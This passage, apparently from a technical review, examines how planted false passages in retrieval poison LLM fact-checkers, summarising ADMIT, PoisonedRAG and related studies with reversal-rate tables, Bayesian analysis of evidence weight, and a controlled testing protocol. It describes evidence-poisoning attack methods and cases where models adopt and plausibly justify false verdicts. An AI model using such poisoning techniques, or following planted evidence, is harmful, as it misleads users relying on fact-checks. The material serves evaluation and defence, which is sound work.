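With one false passage among ten, GPT-4o reversed its verdict on no more than half of the targeted claims in any dataset, which gives some support to the expectation that credible evidence would help. But it still reversed on two in five, which is too many to publish its verdicts without review, and it was among the better models. Averaged over all eleven verifiers and all four datasets, the reversal rate is about 50% with one planted passage in ten and about 75% with five.

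The first planted passage usually caused most of the reversals. On FEVER, one passage reversed 44 of GPT-4o's verdicts, and adding four more raised the total by only 19. On HealthVer, however, GPT-4o reversed its verdict on 21 claims with one planted passage, 40 with two and 54 with three, a rise much too large to be due to chance.

On FEVER with one planted passage, reversal rates varied by model from 30% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 69% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. Size didn't obviously help, since Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama did about as well as the 70-billion one. In Wu and colleagues' ten-passage results, the three reasoning models reversed less often on average than the open-source models and somewhat more often than the commercial ones. This doesn't support their claim that models built for reasoning were more vulnerable than other families, but it does show that step-by-step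 reasoning gave these models no special protection.

### Were the planted passages really responsible?

Wu and colleagues set each claim's starting verdict using five clean passages, so a verdict in the ten-passage test might have changed just because the verifier received more text. A repeat run with ten clean passages would measure this. Without one, a comparison attack in the paper gives a rough upper limit. It planted instructions instead of false evidence, and these had little effect on GPT-4o, reversing 4% to 8% of its verdicts on FEVER and no more than 18% in any dataset. Those figures include any reversals caused by chance or by the extra passages. The rate of such reversals is therefore well below the 44% and 48% that one false passage produced on FEVER and SciFact. The gap is smaller on HealthVer, where one planted instruction reversed 15% of verdicts and one false passage reversed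 21%.

The reversals reported for the other ten verifiers may not all be real. Wu and colleagues refer to "the verifier" when describing how they selected claims, and the default verifier is GPT-4o. If they used GPT-4o's starting verdicts for the other models, without first testing each model in the absence of planted evidence, some "reversals" may be claims on which a model disagreed with GPT-4o from the start. GPT-4o's own figures are therefore the safest to quote.

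The comparison attacks also show how much a test's results depend on the quality of its false passages. The table gives GPT-4o's reversal rates when one passage in ten is planted.

| Source of the planted passage | FEVER | HealthVer | SciFact | Climate-FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinfo-QA, an earlier method | 10% | 15% | 27% | 24% |
| PoisonedRAG | 19% | 22% | 28% | 37% |
| ADMIT | 44% | 21% | 48% | 40% |

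A builder who tested a FEVER-like service with the weakest of these attacks would see a reversal rate of 10% and might approve it, though a more careful attacker would reach 44% on the same system. Any reported rate is specific to the attack used, and a low one may only mean that the tester chose a weak attack. HealthVer is an exception, since one ADMIT passage did no better there than one PoisonedRAG passage.

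### Whether more credible passages help

Wu and colleagues ran everything with both five and ten retrieved passages, so their appendix lets readers compare results when the number of planted passages stays the same and the number of clean ones increases. They give this comparison little attention. These are GPT-4o's reversal rates.

| Planted passages | Places left for clean passages | FEVER | HealthVer | SciFact | Climate-FEVER |
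|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 43% | 23% | 44% | 38% |
| 1 | 9 | 44% | 21% | 48% | 40% |
| 4 | 1 | 63% | 73% | 56% | 73% |
| 4 | 6 | 57% | 57% | 75% | 67% |
| 5 | 0 | 81% | 78% | 95% | 81% |
| 5 | 5 | 63% | 59% | 82% | 67% |

With one planted passage, increasing the number of clean passages from four to nine made no visible difference. The average reversal rate across all eleven models rose slightly, from about 46% to about 50%, though the five-passage starting verdicts could account for that. With five planted passages, adding five clean ones lowered GPT-4o's rate by 13 to 19 points, but it still reversed its verdict on well over half the claims.

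The first clean passage may prevent more reversals than later ones. On SciFact, GPT-4o reversed its verdict on 95% of claims when planted passages could fill every place, and on 56% when one clean passage replaced a planted one. Gemini 2.0 Flash went from 94% to 62% and GPT-3.5 Turbo from 97% to 68%. The drops are smaller on the other datasets, and GPT-4o's SciFact rate rises again to 75% with six clean passages, which is hard to explain if every clean passage counts against the false ones. A likely reason is that the passages ranked sixth to tenth are less relevant, since a SciFact claim may have only one abstract that addresses it.

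This also helps to reconcile ADMIT with Zou and colleagues' finding that their attack weakened when more than five passages were retrieved. In their tests, a larger k brought in the first credible passages, whereas ADMIT's one-planted condition already included some. Raising k is probably worth trying when the refutation ranks just below the cut-off, but there is little reason to expect five more passages on the same topic to help a verifier that already has a refutation.

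The share of planted passages in the context is a poor predictor of the verdict on its own. GPT-4o reversed its verdict on 43% of FEVER claims when one of five passages was planted and on 53% when two of ten were, although the share was 20% both times. On SciFact the rates were 44% and 65%. A test report should therefore give the numbers of planted and refuting passages as well as the share.

### Where the 86% comes from

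The abstract of ADMIT first reports a higher figure, an average reversal rate of 86% at a pool share of 0.93 per million, then says the attack remains robust in the presence of strong counter-evidence. The 86% is almost certainly not the rate with counter-evidence present, though a reader could easily take it that way.

That pool share corresponds to five planted passages in a collection the size of FEVER's. With five planted in ten, the average over all models and datasets is about 75%, so the 86% can't come from that condition. For five planted passages, Wu and colleagues separately report averages of 90% for open-source models, 84% for commercial ones and 86% for reasoning models. These come to about 87% when weighted by the number of models in each group, and they match the appendix results for five planted in five. In that condition, planted passages took 89% to 98% of the places, so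 the verifier read an average of about half a clean passage per claim on HealthVer and less on the other datasets.

The headline result therefore describes much the same situation as PoisonedRAG, in which the model is given little except false text. For mixed evidence, with five planted passages and five clean ones, the paper's own summary figures are 80% for open-source models, 67% for reasoning models and 65% for commercial systems. Those results are bad, but when only one passage in ten is planted, the figure is closer to 50%, or about 38% for GPT-4o alone.

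### How much refutation the verifier saw

"Clean" in this test means only that nobody planted the passage. Wu and colleagues do not report how many clean passages contradicted the verdict the attacker wanted. For half of the claims, the starting verdict was "supported", so a passage contradicting the attacker's verdict would be one that supports the claim.

One of the paper's SciFact examples concerns the claim that supplements of certain fatty acids are associated with lower rates of eczema in one-year-olds. The evidence printed beside the claim is about how cells release calcium, which is irrelevant. But the verifiers' answers refer to a trial of these supplements in pregnant women, so they did receive something relevant. The retrieved set evidently mixed relevant and irrelevant passages, and nobody outside the study can tell how many addressed the claim.

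A definite starting verdict doesn't show how many good refutations the verifier had retrieved, because the prompt didn't forbid it to rely on what it had learned in training. The reversal rates are therefore an average over claims with several good refutations in the retrieved set, claims with one, and perhaps some with none. The rate for a verifier that has read three clear refutations could be much lower. There is some evidence that it would not fall to zero, since GPT-4o still reversed its verdict on 52% of the FEVER claims it had judged correctly both from memory and from the clean passages.

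The verifiers also saw only the text of each passage, without a separate record of its publisher or date, which Wu and colleagues list among the study's limitations. In the Harnwick case, a human checker would give the council's own minutes more weight than a page from an unknown site. A verifier that receives both as plain paragraphs has to infer their origin from the wording, and the writer of a false passage can name any source. The experiment doesn't show whether supplying the publisher and date would lower the reversal rate considerably or hardly at all.

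Most of the eleven models date from 2024 and early 2025, and much more capable ones have since replaced them, so 44% should not be quoted as the rate for a fact-checker built in late 2026. Newer models may still have the problem, because the larger models and the reasoning models in this test showed no consistent advantage. Someone who has to approve a current system needs a new measurement on that system.

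### Justifications for reversed verdicts

Wu and colleagues also report that, across all models and datasets, every explanation given for a reversed verdict supported the new verdict and showed no sign of manipulation or inconsistency. One claim was that the rapper Jay-Z had approved *The Grey Album*, a remix of his work. In its explanation, the verifier, o1-mini, cited reports that he had, but relied instead on what it called the primary context and concluded that he hadn't. A reader would probably think it had weighed the evidence carefully.

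The 100% figure is doubtful, though. Wu and colleagues define the measure but don't describe how they scored it, and they say elsewhere in the paper that models often gave the attacker's verdict on closed-ended claims while expressing doubts about the quality of the evidence. At least one of their printed examples also contradicts the figure. The claim was that Florida is the only US state bordering both the Gulf of Mexico and the Atlantic, and a planted passage said that Alabama does too. The model, o1-mini, answered "refuted" but explained that only Florida borders both and that the evidence didn't support the assertion about Alabama. It had rejected the false passage, but had apparently applied its label to the assertion about Alabama instead of the claim it was checking.

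A builder can catch mistakes of that kind by checking whether the label agrees with the explanation, and can send heavily hedged answers to a person. Neither step helps with the Jay-Z case, where the label and explanation agree but are both wrong. Reviewers who read only the explanation would approve most of these reversals. To catch them, reviewers would need to open the passages and find out where each one came from.

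Justifications look much the same when the attack fails. In one example, o1-mini correctly refuted a claim that the sea level around Tuvalu isn't rising. It mentioned a leaked report supporting the claim, then relied on tide-gauge readings and what most of the other passages said. The reasoning is sound, but it has the same form as the Jay-Z answer (some reports say one thing, the main evidence says another), so a reader can't tell from the form which side is true.

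### Misleading evidence that nobody planted

Zeng and colleagues collected Reddit discussions in a dataset called RAGuard. Unlike ADMIT's passages, these discussions were not written to target a fact-checker. They define a misleading document as one that distorts the facts through framing, omission or bias, even if it contains some truth. Of the 16,331 documents, 11.1% were misleading, 16.4% supported the correct verdict and 72.5% were irrelevant, so misleading documents were a minority even among the relevant ones.

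Zeng and colleagues tested each system with the claim alone, with documents it retrieved from the whole collection, and with all the documents linked to that claim. The retrieved documents lowered accuracy, and the linked documents lowered it further. Most claims had no linked document that contained the answer, so there was often nothing to contradict a misleading one. In most tests of this kind, the documents collected for a claim do contain the answer, so providing them makes the task easier.

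RAGuard is only partly comparable with ADMIT. Its helpful documents outnumbered its misleading ones overall, but the totals don't show how many claims had both. RAGuard offers stronger evidence that ordinary online argument can lead a verifier away from a correct answer than that a few false documents can do so when most of the documents are true.

### False evidence with nothing against it

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Facade of Truth*, measured how much false evidence sways newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025). They used real news articles in eight subject areas to produce 4,800 false claims at three levels of difficulty, from plain contradictions of the facts to subtle distortions. They fabricated supporting evidence for each claim. The models rated their belief in each claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe), first without the evidence and then with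 it.

| Model | Claims | No evidence | First-draft evidence | Revised evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Easy | 1.19 | 1.26 | 2.86 |
| GPT-5 | Hard | 1.94 | 1.72 | 3.91 |
| Qwen-turbo | Easy | 1.28 | 1.44 | 3.00 |
| Qwen-turbo | Hard | 2.03 | 2.15 | 4.05 |
| Qwen-turbo, reasoning off | Easy | 1.38 | 1.55 | 2.37 |
| Qwen-turbo, reasoning off | Hard | 2.09 | 2.23 | 3.36 |

Crude fabrications had little effect on GPT-5's acceptance of the false claims overall, and reduced it on the hard ones. Revised fabrications moved the model from rejecting the claims to accepting them. As with ADMIT, a test that used only careless false evidence would have made the model look very resistant. Qwen-turbo, a model from Alibaba, was compared with reasoning on and off, with no other setting changed. After reading the revised evidence, it accepted the false claims more strongly with reasoning on.

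Wan and colleagues summarise the effect as an average rise of 93% in belief scores, but a percentage doesn't mean much on a scale that starts at 1. On the hard claims, GPT-5's score rose by about two points out of a possible four. A single item of revised evidence produced most of the effect. The fabricated evidence also changed GPT-5's advice in 29% of cases when the researchers asked it 800 practical questions, such as whether to get vaccinated.

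However, the models saw only the claim and the fabricated evidence, with no credible passage that contradicted them. Someone who reads several consistent reports of a plausible event, and nothing against it, has some reason to believe it, so a score of 3.91 on a subtle distortion isn't plainly irrational. The easy claims are more worrying, because GPT-5 almost completely rejected them at first and then moved close to the middle of the scale. The experiment shows that fabricated evidence can outweigh a 2025 model's initial judgment, but it didn't test how GPT-5 would respond if it also saw the Harnwick minutes.

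The same gap affects the remedy Wan and colleagues propose. A second model reads each item of evidence, describes the intent behind it, and puts that description before the item as a warning. With GPT-4.1 writing the warnings, GPT-5's score on hard claims fell from 3.91 to 2.81, still well above the 1.94 it gave without evidence. GPT-4.1 had also written the false evidence, which may have made it easier to recognise. When GPT-5 wrote the warnings, the score fell only to 3.37.

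Before adopting the method, Wan and colleagues checked that a model could detect intent, and GPT-5 classified about 99% of the items as supporting the claim directly or indirectly. But an honest report in favour of a true claim also supports it. Every item in the test was deceptive, so the test could not measure how often the model would wrongly flag honest evidence. If a fact-checker attached the same warning to the council's minutes, the warning would not help it.

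## Finding out why a few false passages outweigh many true ones

In tests by Wu and colleagues, GPT-4o reversed 44 of 100 FEVER verdicts when one of ten passages was planted. Sometimes one passage should outweigh nine. If nine blog posts repeat a rumour that Harnwick banned leaf blowers, but the council's minutes record that it voted the ban down, a verifier should follow the minutes. A tester therefore needs a standard for how much weight each passage deserved before looking for the fault in a verifier.

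### The weight each passage deserves

Probability theory supplies one. Suppose a verifier starts with some odds that the Harnwick claim is false. Each passage it reads has a likelihood ratio L, which is the probability of finding that passage if the claim is false, divided by the probability of finding it if the claim is true. If the passages are independent, Bayes' rule gives

odds after reading = odds before reading × L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ

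A ratio above 1 counts against the claim, a ratio below 1 counts for it, and a ratio of 1 means the passage is not evidence either way.

A refutation with a ratio of 2 is weak evidence, because it is only twice as likely to turn up if the claim is false as if it is true. But nine independent refutations of this kind multiply the odds that the claim is false by 2⁹, or 512. If all nine are copies of one newspaper report, the first still has a ratio of 2, but the other eight sites would have copied the report whether or not it was right, so their ratios are 1. Together, the nine then multiply the odds by only 2.

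Assume that the starting odds are even, one passage favours the claim by 50 to 1, and each refutation counts 2 to 1 against it. If nine refutations are independent, the final odds are 512 to 50, or about ten to one, that the claim is false. If they are copies of one another, they count as one, and the final odds are 50 to 2, or 25 to one, that the claim is true. Both cases have nine passages against one, but the correct verdicts are opposite, so counting passages can't be the right rule.

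Most real evidence falls between these cases. Two Harnwick reporters who sat through the same meeting wrote separate articles, but both would be wrong if the chair misread the vote result.

The ratio also depends on how easily someone could produce the passage if the claim were false. As an invented example, suppose a detailed report of a ban turns up for half of all true claims of this kind and, through honest error, for 1% of false ones. Such a report favours the claim by 50 to 1. If people also plant similar reports for a fifth of false claims, one turns up for about 21% of them, and the ratio drops to about 2.4 to 1, even though the text of the report is the same. A verifier that learned from mostly honest writing how much weight to give a detailed report will probably give it too much where people plant evidence.

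This standard narrows down what went wrong in the ADMIT tests. With only one planted passage, GPT-4o had no false evidence to count twice, so its 44 reversals must have another cause. It must have given that passage too much weight, found too little evidence in the clean ones, or started with a weak or mistaken belief. With five planted passages, all from one attacker, double-counting may help explain why reversals rose so steeply on HealthVer. The lack of change when clean passages increased from four to nine isn't necessarily an error, because several Wikipedia passages on one topic may add little to one another.

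### Copied and independent passages

Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, measured double-counting directly. They say two passages share a root for a claim if the relevant information in both comes from the same place, such as one measurement or one press release. Two articles can share a root for one claim but not for another.

In the main experiment, researchers showed a model four 40-word extracts from one document, either as a single record or as four records, with the same words in the same order. They measured how the model divided its probability between two fixed answers. Splitting the document into four records raised the probability of the answer the document favoured by 10 to 33 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of question. When the four extracts came from four separate sources, merging them into one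 record lowered the probability of the answer they favoured by 9 to 32 points. The models were small and open, with about 4 to 8 billion parameters.

The four-record version also contained extra headers and identifiers. When Liu and colleagues gave both versions the same number of headers and the same length, the effect shrank to between 1 and 13 points, and only 12 of 16 confidence intervals excluded zero. Much of the original effect therefore probably came from these additions. The remaining effect may be understandable, since a person who saw four separate records might well assume they came from four sources. That assumption is unsafe in a retrieval system, which usually splits long documents into passages before searching them. A builder who chooses shorter passages may be giving long documents more weight without meaning to.

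Being swayed by exact copies is harder to justify, because a copy adds no new evidence. Four copies of one record moved the probability by 9 to 52 points across six models. When three of the models wrote out an answer, copying shifted the yes or no at the start of the answer by 16 to 21 points.

The effect of rewording varies by model. For 48 pairs of fictional products, Liu and colleagues wrote four records in different genres that all restated the same three facts. Presenting these as four records instead of one moved Phi-4-mini 27 points towards the repeated side, Qwen3-8B 18 and Qwen3-4B 10, but it moved Mistral-7B 4 points the other way. Order mattered even more in a companion test with independent sources. Merging them moved Qwen3-8B 41 points away from their side in one order and 50 points towards it in the reverse order. Averaging the two gives a gain of only about 4 points, which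 hides the effect of order.

Other researchers have found similar behaviour in question answering. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, collected 15,058 documents on 1,635 controversial questions and found that paraphrases of one argument could influence a model more than distinct, independent support. Liu and colleagues report that Schuster, Gautam and Markert, in *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), tested 13 open models and found that repetition could reverse a model's preference for the more credible source. Liu and colleagues also describe a 2026 study by Ross and colleagues, with no attacker, in which duplicates and paraphrases barely improved accuracy while diverse documents improved it a lot. Repetition therefore seems able to change a model's answer without adding useful information.

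Newer and larger models do better when told where each report came from. For *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and Lu wrote 500 fictional scenarios that state who observed an event and who only passed the observation on. They first repeated a report, then had a second speaker pass on the same observation, and finally gave the second speaker a separate observation. The table shows how many percentage points each step moved the model's choices on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. A minus sign means the choices moved the other way.

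| Model | Same report repeated | Second speaker, same observation | Second speaker, separate observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.0 | 5.7 | 58.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −23.0 | −1.3 | 42.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | −2.7 | 6.7 | 35.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.3 | 9.7 | 27.0 |

By the Bayesian standard, the first two columns should be close to zero and the third should be large. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 comes closest. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, the two steps that added no evidence moved choices by 27 points in total, as much as the step that added an independent observation. Choices by GPT-6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, barely changed with the second speaker but moved 23 points away when a report was repeated, which the standard doesn't justify either.

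These models were larger than those in the record-splitting experiment, and the scenarios also specified who had observed what, so it isn't clear which difference explains the result. The second difference matters for fact-checking because a verifier usually receives paragraphs without that information. Liu and colleagues prove that no rule can always tell from text alone whether passages share a source if the same passages could have come from either one source or several. A system can guess from similar wording, but to be sure it needs a record of where each passage came from.

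### Evidence that looks rigorous

A single false passage can still mislead a verifier that misjudges its quality. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested this with a simulated workplace discussion in which four sources give conflicting estimates of a number. They varied only how one source, the analyst, presented its estimate: as a bare assertion, with a sensible description of a method, with the same description and valid statistics, with the same description and impossible statistics, or with a technical description of a method unsuited to the task. They ran more than a million trials on six models, with scenarios about customer retention, marketing and public health.

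They measured the analyst's influence with the Source Preference Index:

SPI = (y − c) / (a − c)

Here y is the model's estimate, a is the analyst's figure and c is the mean of the other sources that took a side. An index of 0 means that the model's estimate matched the mean of the other sources, and 1 means that it matched the analyst's figure. In one trial, the other sources put customer retention at about 82% and the analyst put it at 49%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated 52% to 55%, which gives an index between 0.82 and 0.91.

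In that trial, the analyst reported a 95% confidence interval 0.06 percentage points wide. Other versions of the scenario used an interval of 74.97% to 75.03% from 2,400 customers. A sample of that size gives an interval about 3.5 points wide, so the reported one is nearly 60 times too narrow. Sonnet identified the interval as suspicious but still gave the analyst significant weight.

The table shows the average index when the analyst disagreed with everyone else. The last two columns are for runs in which the instructions included a checklist of the exact statistical errors to look for. Their values are the ordinary values plus the reported changes.

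| Model | Valid statistics | Impossible statistics | Valid, with checklist | Impossible, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.36 |

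Without the checklist, impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones did, relative to a description of the method alone. Unsuitable technical jargon gave the analyst hardly more influence than a bare assertion, so difficult words alone don't explain the models' responses.

As Pradhan and Goley accept, it's reasonable to give one source that explains its method more weight than three that only assert a number. The fact-checkers' mistake is that the weight they give hardly depends on whether the reported numbers are possible.

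They argue that the models can detect these errors but don't use that ability when combining sources. The evidence for this varies by scenario. When a model reviewed the analyst's message on its own, it identified the impossible retention interval at least 95% of the time. In the public-health scenario, five of the six models identified the flaw in 75% to 97% of reviews, yet the flawed statistics gained the analyst slightly more influence than valid ones. That is good evidence that the models had an ability they didn't use. But no model found the marketing error more than 23% of the time even on its own, so the models mostly couldn't detect that error in the first place.

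The retention results are also less discouraging than the average suggests. A separate measure is the analyst's share of the combined influence of all four sources. For Opus 4.5, that share was 72% when the analyst gave valid statistics and 60% when the statistics were impossible or absent. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 showed the same pattern. In these models, including an impossible interval neither raised nor lowered the analyst's share compared with giving no statistics.

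Pradhan and Goley's checklist widened the gap between how much models trusted valid and impossible statistics in all six models, for example from 0.01 to 0.22 for Opus 4.5. This partly contradicts their conclusion that their prompts produced blanket scepticism rather than discernment, which they based on the fact that models that trusted impossible statistics less also trusted valid ones less. The checklist also changed how much models trusted valid evidence, and nobody running a fact-checker will know the exact error in advance. A general instruction to think critically made no meaningful difference.

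They also trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of two of the models. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, classifiers trained in one scenario scored 0.83 and 0.92 at telling suitable from unsuitable methods in another. For telling valid from impossible numbers, scores fell from about 0.87 when the models read the message alone to 0.52 and 0.56 when they read all four sources. This fits the idea that the check largely disappears when models combine sources, although a simple classifier can miss information that a model holds in a more complicated form.

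A single planted passage is often in the analyst's position, alone against the rest. In further tests on Qwen 32B, the wording of the analyst's message strongly affected the estimate when the analyst was alone and had almost no effect when most of the others agreed. The index alone can't establish this difference, because agreement brings a and c closer together and makes the index less sensitive. Index values can be safely compared only between tests with the same number of sources on each side.

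### Knowing which source is better without relying on it

Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap between what models can recognise and what they use. In one test, two sources disagreed about a fact. One had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. They asked each model which source had the better record and, in a separate request, which answer it chose. Then they swapped the two records and asked again.

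By the Bayesian standard, the swap should reverse every choice. With two possible answers, a report from a source that is right seven times in eight is 7-to-1 evidence for its answer, while a report from a source that is right half the time gives no information. The better source stays ahead even after allowing for the small sample of eight reports.

| Model | Identified the better source | Change in choices after the swap, points |
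|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0% | 100.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0% | 88.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0% | 73.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 6.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 |

All six models could identify the better source, but their choices ranged from always favouring it to disregarding source quality completely. A verifier's ability to recognise a reliable source therefore doesn't predict its verdicts. GPT-5.4, which was very good at separating copies from independent observations, gave almost no weight to the sources' records.

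The order of the reports had almost no effect on GPT-6 Sol's choices, but it shifted GPT-5.4's by 14 points and Qwen3.5-27B's by 44. Naphade found that models favoured evidence they read first. Retrieval systems often list passages by search score, so if a model is sensitive to order, the search ranking partly determines its verdict.

Some of these habits respond to instructions. When Zhang and colleagues restated the relevant facts for Qwen3.5-27B immediately before the question, without adding new ones, the effect of swapping the records rose from 1 point to 26. Arranging the facts in a structured record did not increase the effect further, but adding a rule about how to weigh evidence raised it to 64. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B never moved by more than 1 point. The larger model's low scores therefore came at least partly from failing to apply information it already had.

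### What the model believed beforehand

The first term in Bayes' rule is the odds before reading any evidence, which a language model gets from its training. A verifier that learned in training that Harnwick rejected the ban should need more evidence to conclude otherwise than one that has no information about Harnwick.

Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*. They asked seven models about each claim several times without evidence, and counted a model as confident on a claim if it gave the same verdict every time. They then gave each model false evidence on claims it had got right and accurate evidence on claims it had got wrong. The persistence rate is how often a model kept a correct verdict, and the correction rate is how often it fixed a wrong one. The table covers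 five of the models, and its last two columns include only claims on which the model was confident.

| Model | Right with no evidence | Right before and after false evidence | Persistence rate | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3 | 64.2% | 45.1% | 71.7% | 40.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.0% | 33.0% | 56.3% | 43.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 87.7% | 44.7% | 50.6% | 29.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.5% | 25.3% | 40.2% | 24.7% |
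| Llama 3 8B | 61.3% | 18.8% | 30.0% | 30.8% |

Without evidence, Qwen3-32B was far more accurate than DeepSeek-v3. When both were given false evidence, Qwen's accuracy fell 43 points and DeepSeek's fell 19, which left them level. A builder who compared only their accuracy without evidence would have learned little about how well they resist misleading passages.

Sun and colleagues calculate a margin by adding the persistence and correction rates and subtracting 1. A positive margin means that accurate evidence corrects a model more often than false evidence misleads it. Among confident verdicts, DeepSeek's margin is 0.12 and Qwen's is −0.20. The published figures, 0.235 and −0.115, are equally weighted sums of the margins for confident and unconfident verdicts, although fewer than 5% of Qwen's verdicts were unconfident.

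When shown false evidence, DeepSeek was more likely to keep a correct verdict if it was confident, but Qwen was not. DeepSeek kept 72% of its confident correct verdicts and 44% of the rest, as expected if confidence reflects knowledge. Qwen kept 51% of its confident correct verdicts and 61% of the rest, so the confident ones were, if anything, easier to overturn. False evidence overturned 70% of Llama's confident correct verdicts, yet accurate evidence corrected only 31% of its confident mistakes. When the claims concerned events after Llama's training, accurate evidence corrected 95% of its confident mistakes. Every claim in that set was true, so the result can't show how Llama would have treated a false report of a recent event.

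None of these tests mixed true and false passages. The best evidence on mixtures is a smaller comparison in which Wu and colleagues sorted FEVER claims by what was in GPT-4o's memory. The attack reversed 52% of verdicts, the rate mentioned earlier, when memory, the clean passages and the correct label all agreed, and 75% when memory and the clean passages disagreed. When neither settled the claim, the attack produced the verdict the attacker wanted 98% of the time. The overall rate on FEVER was 63%, which matches the result of the test with five planted passages among ten.

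The 98% is a different kind of failure. The verdict before planting was "not enough information", so the attack created a verdict instead of reversing one, and no evidence opposed it. The 75% may also partly reflect the model's memory, because if the clean passages supported "refuted" and the model's memory supported "supported", the planted passages agreed with its memory. The 52% is the most worrying of the three, because both memory and clean evidence supported the right verdict. Wu and colleagues don't give the size of each group, so the gaps between them are uncertain.

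A model's memory and the passages it retrieves can also come from the same source. If a model learned from Wikipedia and then retrieves Wikipedia, agreement between the two is weaker support than it seems. Memory is most useful as a check when a planted passage is newer than the model's training but the claim is about something older.

### How confidence responds to evidence

A model's confidence can change while its verdict stays the same, so confidence might reveal a problem earlier. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) tested whether changes in confidence met four requirements of Bayesian reasoning: supporting evidence should raise confidence, opposing evidence should lower it, irrelevant evidence should not change it, and stronger evidence should change it more. The study used GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, both now old, on science, trivia and arithmetic questions. The results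 below show GPT-4o's stated confidence on 200 science questions.

| Evidence | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 73.0% |
| Accurate | 98.6% | 91.5% |
| Irrelevant | 86.1% | 70.0% |
| False | 87.5% | 67.5% |
| Accurate, plus false versions of half its sentences | 97.7% | 90.5% |

In the last row, GPT-4o read true and false sentences together and hardly lost any accuracy. This seems to conflict with the ADMIT results, but the false sentences only contradicted sentences that the model could also read in full, and the true ones outnumbered them two to one. Nobody had tested and revised the false sentences until they changed an answer, as Wu and colleagues did with theirs.

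Confidence fell by only about one point when the contradictions appeared, so it would have been a poor warning of conflicting evidence. Irrelevant evidence lowered confidence by six points, when it should have had no effect. GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse on arithmetic, where false evidence raised its confidence from 74% to 93% while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%. In the tests of evidence strength, sources that sounded more authoritative or more specific raised stated confidence but didn't always improve accuracy.

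These averages have a weakness as a test of Bayesian updating, because the models reported confidence in whatever answer they gave, and the evidence could change that answer. A fall from 92.5% to 87.5% might mean that a model kept its original answer with less confidence, or that it switched to the false one and reported high confidence in that. Fact-checking avoids this problem because the claim is fixed, so a tester can ask for the probability that it is true before and after each passage.

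### Changing one factor at a time

These studies suggest several reasons why a verifier might follow a false passage, and they show that the reasons differ between models. A builder can find out which reasons apply to a particular verifier by assembling the passages by hand and giving them directly to the model, so that changes in the search results can't affect the outcome.

Each test set needs a claim, a false passage, several credible refutations with known origins, and neutral passages to fill the remaining places. The tester first records the fact-checker's verdict with no passages, then with only the credible and neutral ones. The tester then runs the full set twice to measure chance variation, and afterward changes one factor while keeping everything else the same.

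| Factor | Change | What correct weighing predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Replace neutral passages with further independent refutations | The verdict moves towards "refuted" |
| Copying | Replace neutral passages with reworded copies of one refutation, then separately with copies of the false passage | Almost no change in either case |
| Source label | Swap the named publishers of the false passage and a credible one | The verdict moves towards the side with the better source |
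| Order | Move the false passage from first place to last | No change |
| Specificity | Remove the figures, names and dates from the false passage | Little change, unless the verifier had some way to check those details |

Replacement passages should be about as long as the ones they replace, because a change in length can be mistaken for a change in reasoning. Zhang and colleagues found that adding irrelevant text of matching length cut the effect of order on Qwen3.5-27B from 42 points to 16. The set should also include true claims with a false refutation. Without them, a model that tends to answer "refuted" would seem resistant to planted evidence. Claims with real conflicting search results, such as those in the CONFACT dataset by Ge and colleagues, make a useful second set.

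If the verifier can state a probability, the tester can calculate the likelihood ratio it used by dividing the odds after a change by the odds before it. Suppose the verifier gives a 90% chance that the Harnwick claim is false, and 30% after the tester adds the false passage to the set. The odds fall from 9 to about 0.43, so the verifier treated that passage as favouring the claim by 21 to 1. If adding a copy then lowers the figure to 20%, the verifier has given the copy a ratio of about 1.7 to 1, when it should be 1. Stated probabilities can be unreliable, so the tester should check them against how often the verdict changes over repeated runs.

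Using the same claims before and after each change also makes smaller effects detectable. Suppose that, across 200 claims, a change turns 30 correct verdicts wrong and 10 wrong ones right, a net loss of 10 percentage points in accuracy. The standard error of that loss is √(40 − 20²/200) / 200, or about 3 points. With two separate samples of 200 claims and accuracy near 50%, the standard error would be 5 points, and a 10-point difference would be barely distinguishable from chance.

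Testing factors one at a time can miss effects that depend on two together. In one part of a study, GPT-6 Sol moved by 42 points when a second speaker had a separate observation. In another part, where the sources' past records also varied and had a very large effect, it moved by less than 1 point. A tester who used only the second design would conclude that the model ignored whether sources were independent. After single changes show which factors move the verdict, the tester should vary those factors in pairs, starting with source label and copying, because a real search will often return several copies of a story under different publishers' names.

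## Testing fact-checkers that run their own searches

A verifier that receives its passages from a tester can only discount a suspicious one, while a fact-checker that runs its own searches can investigate further. If its first search on Harnwick returns a report of a ban, it can look for the council's minutes, check whether other newspapers reported the vote, or find out where the story began.

### Why more searching should help

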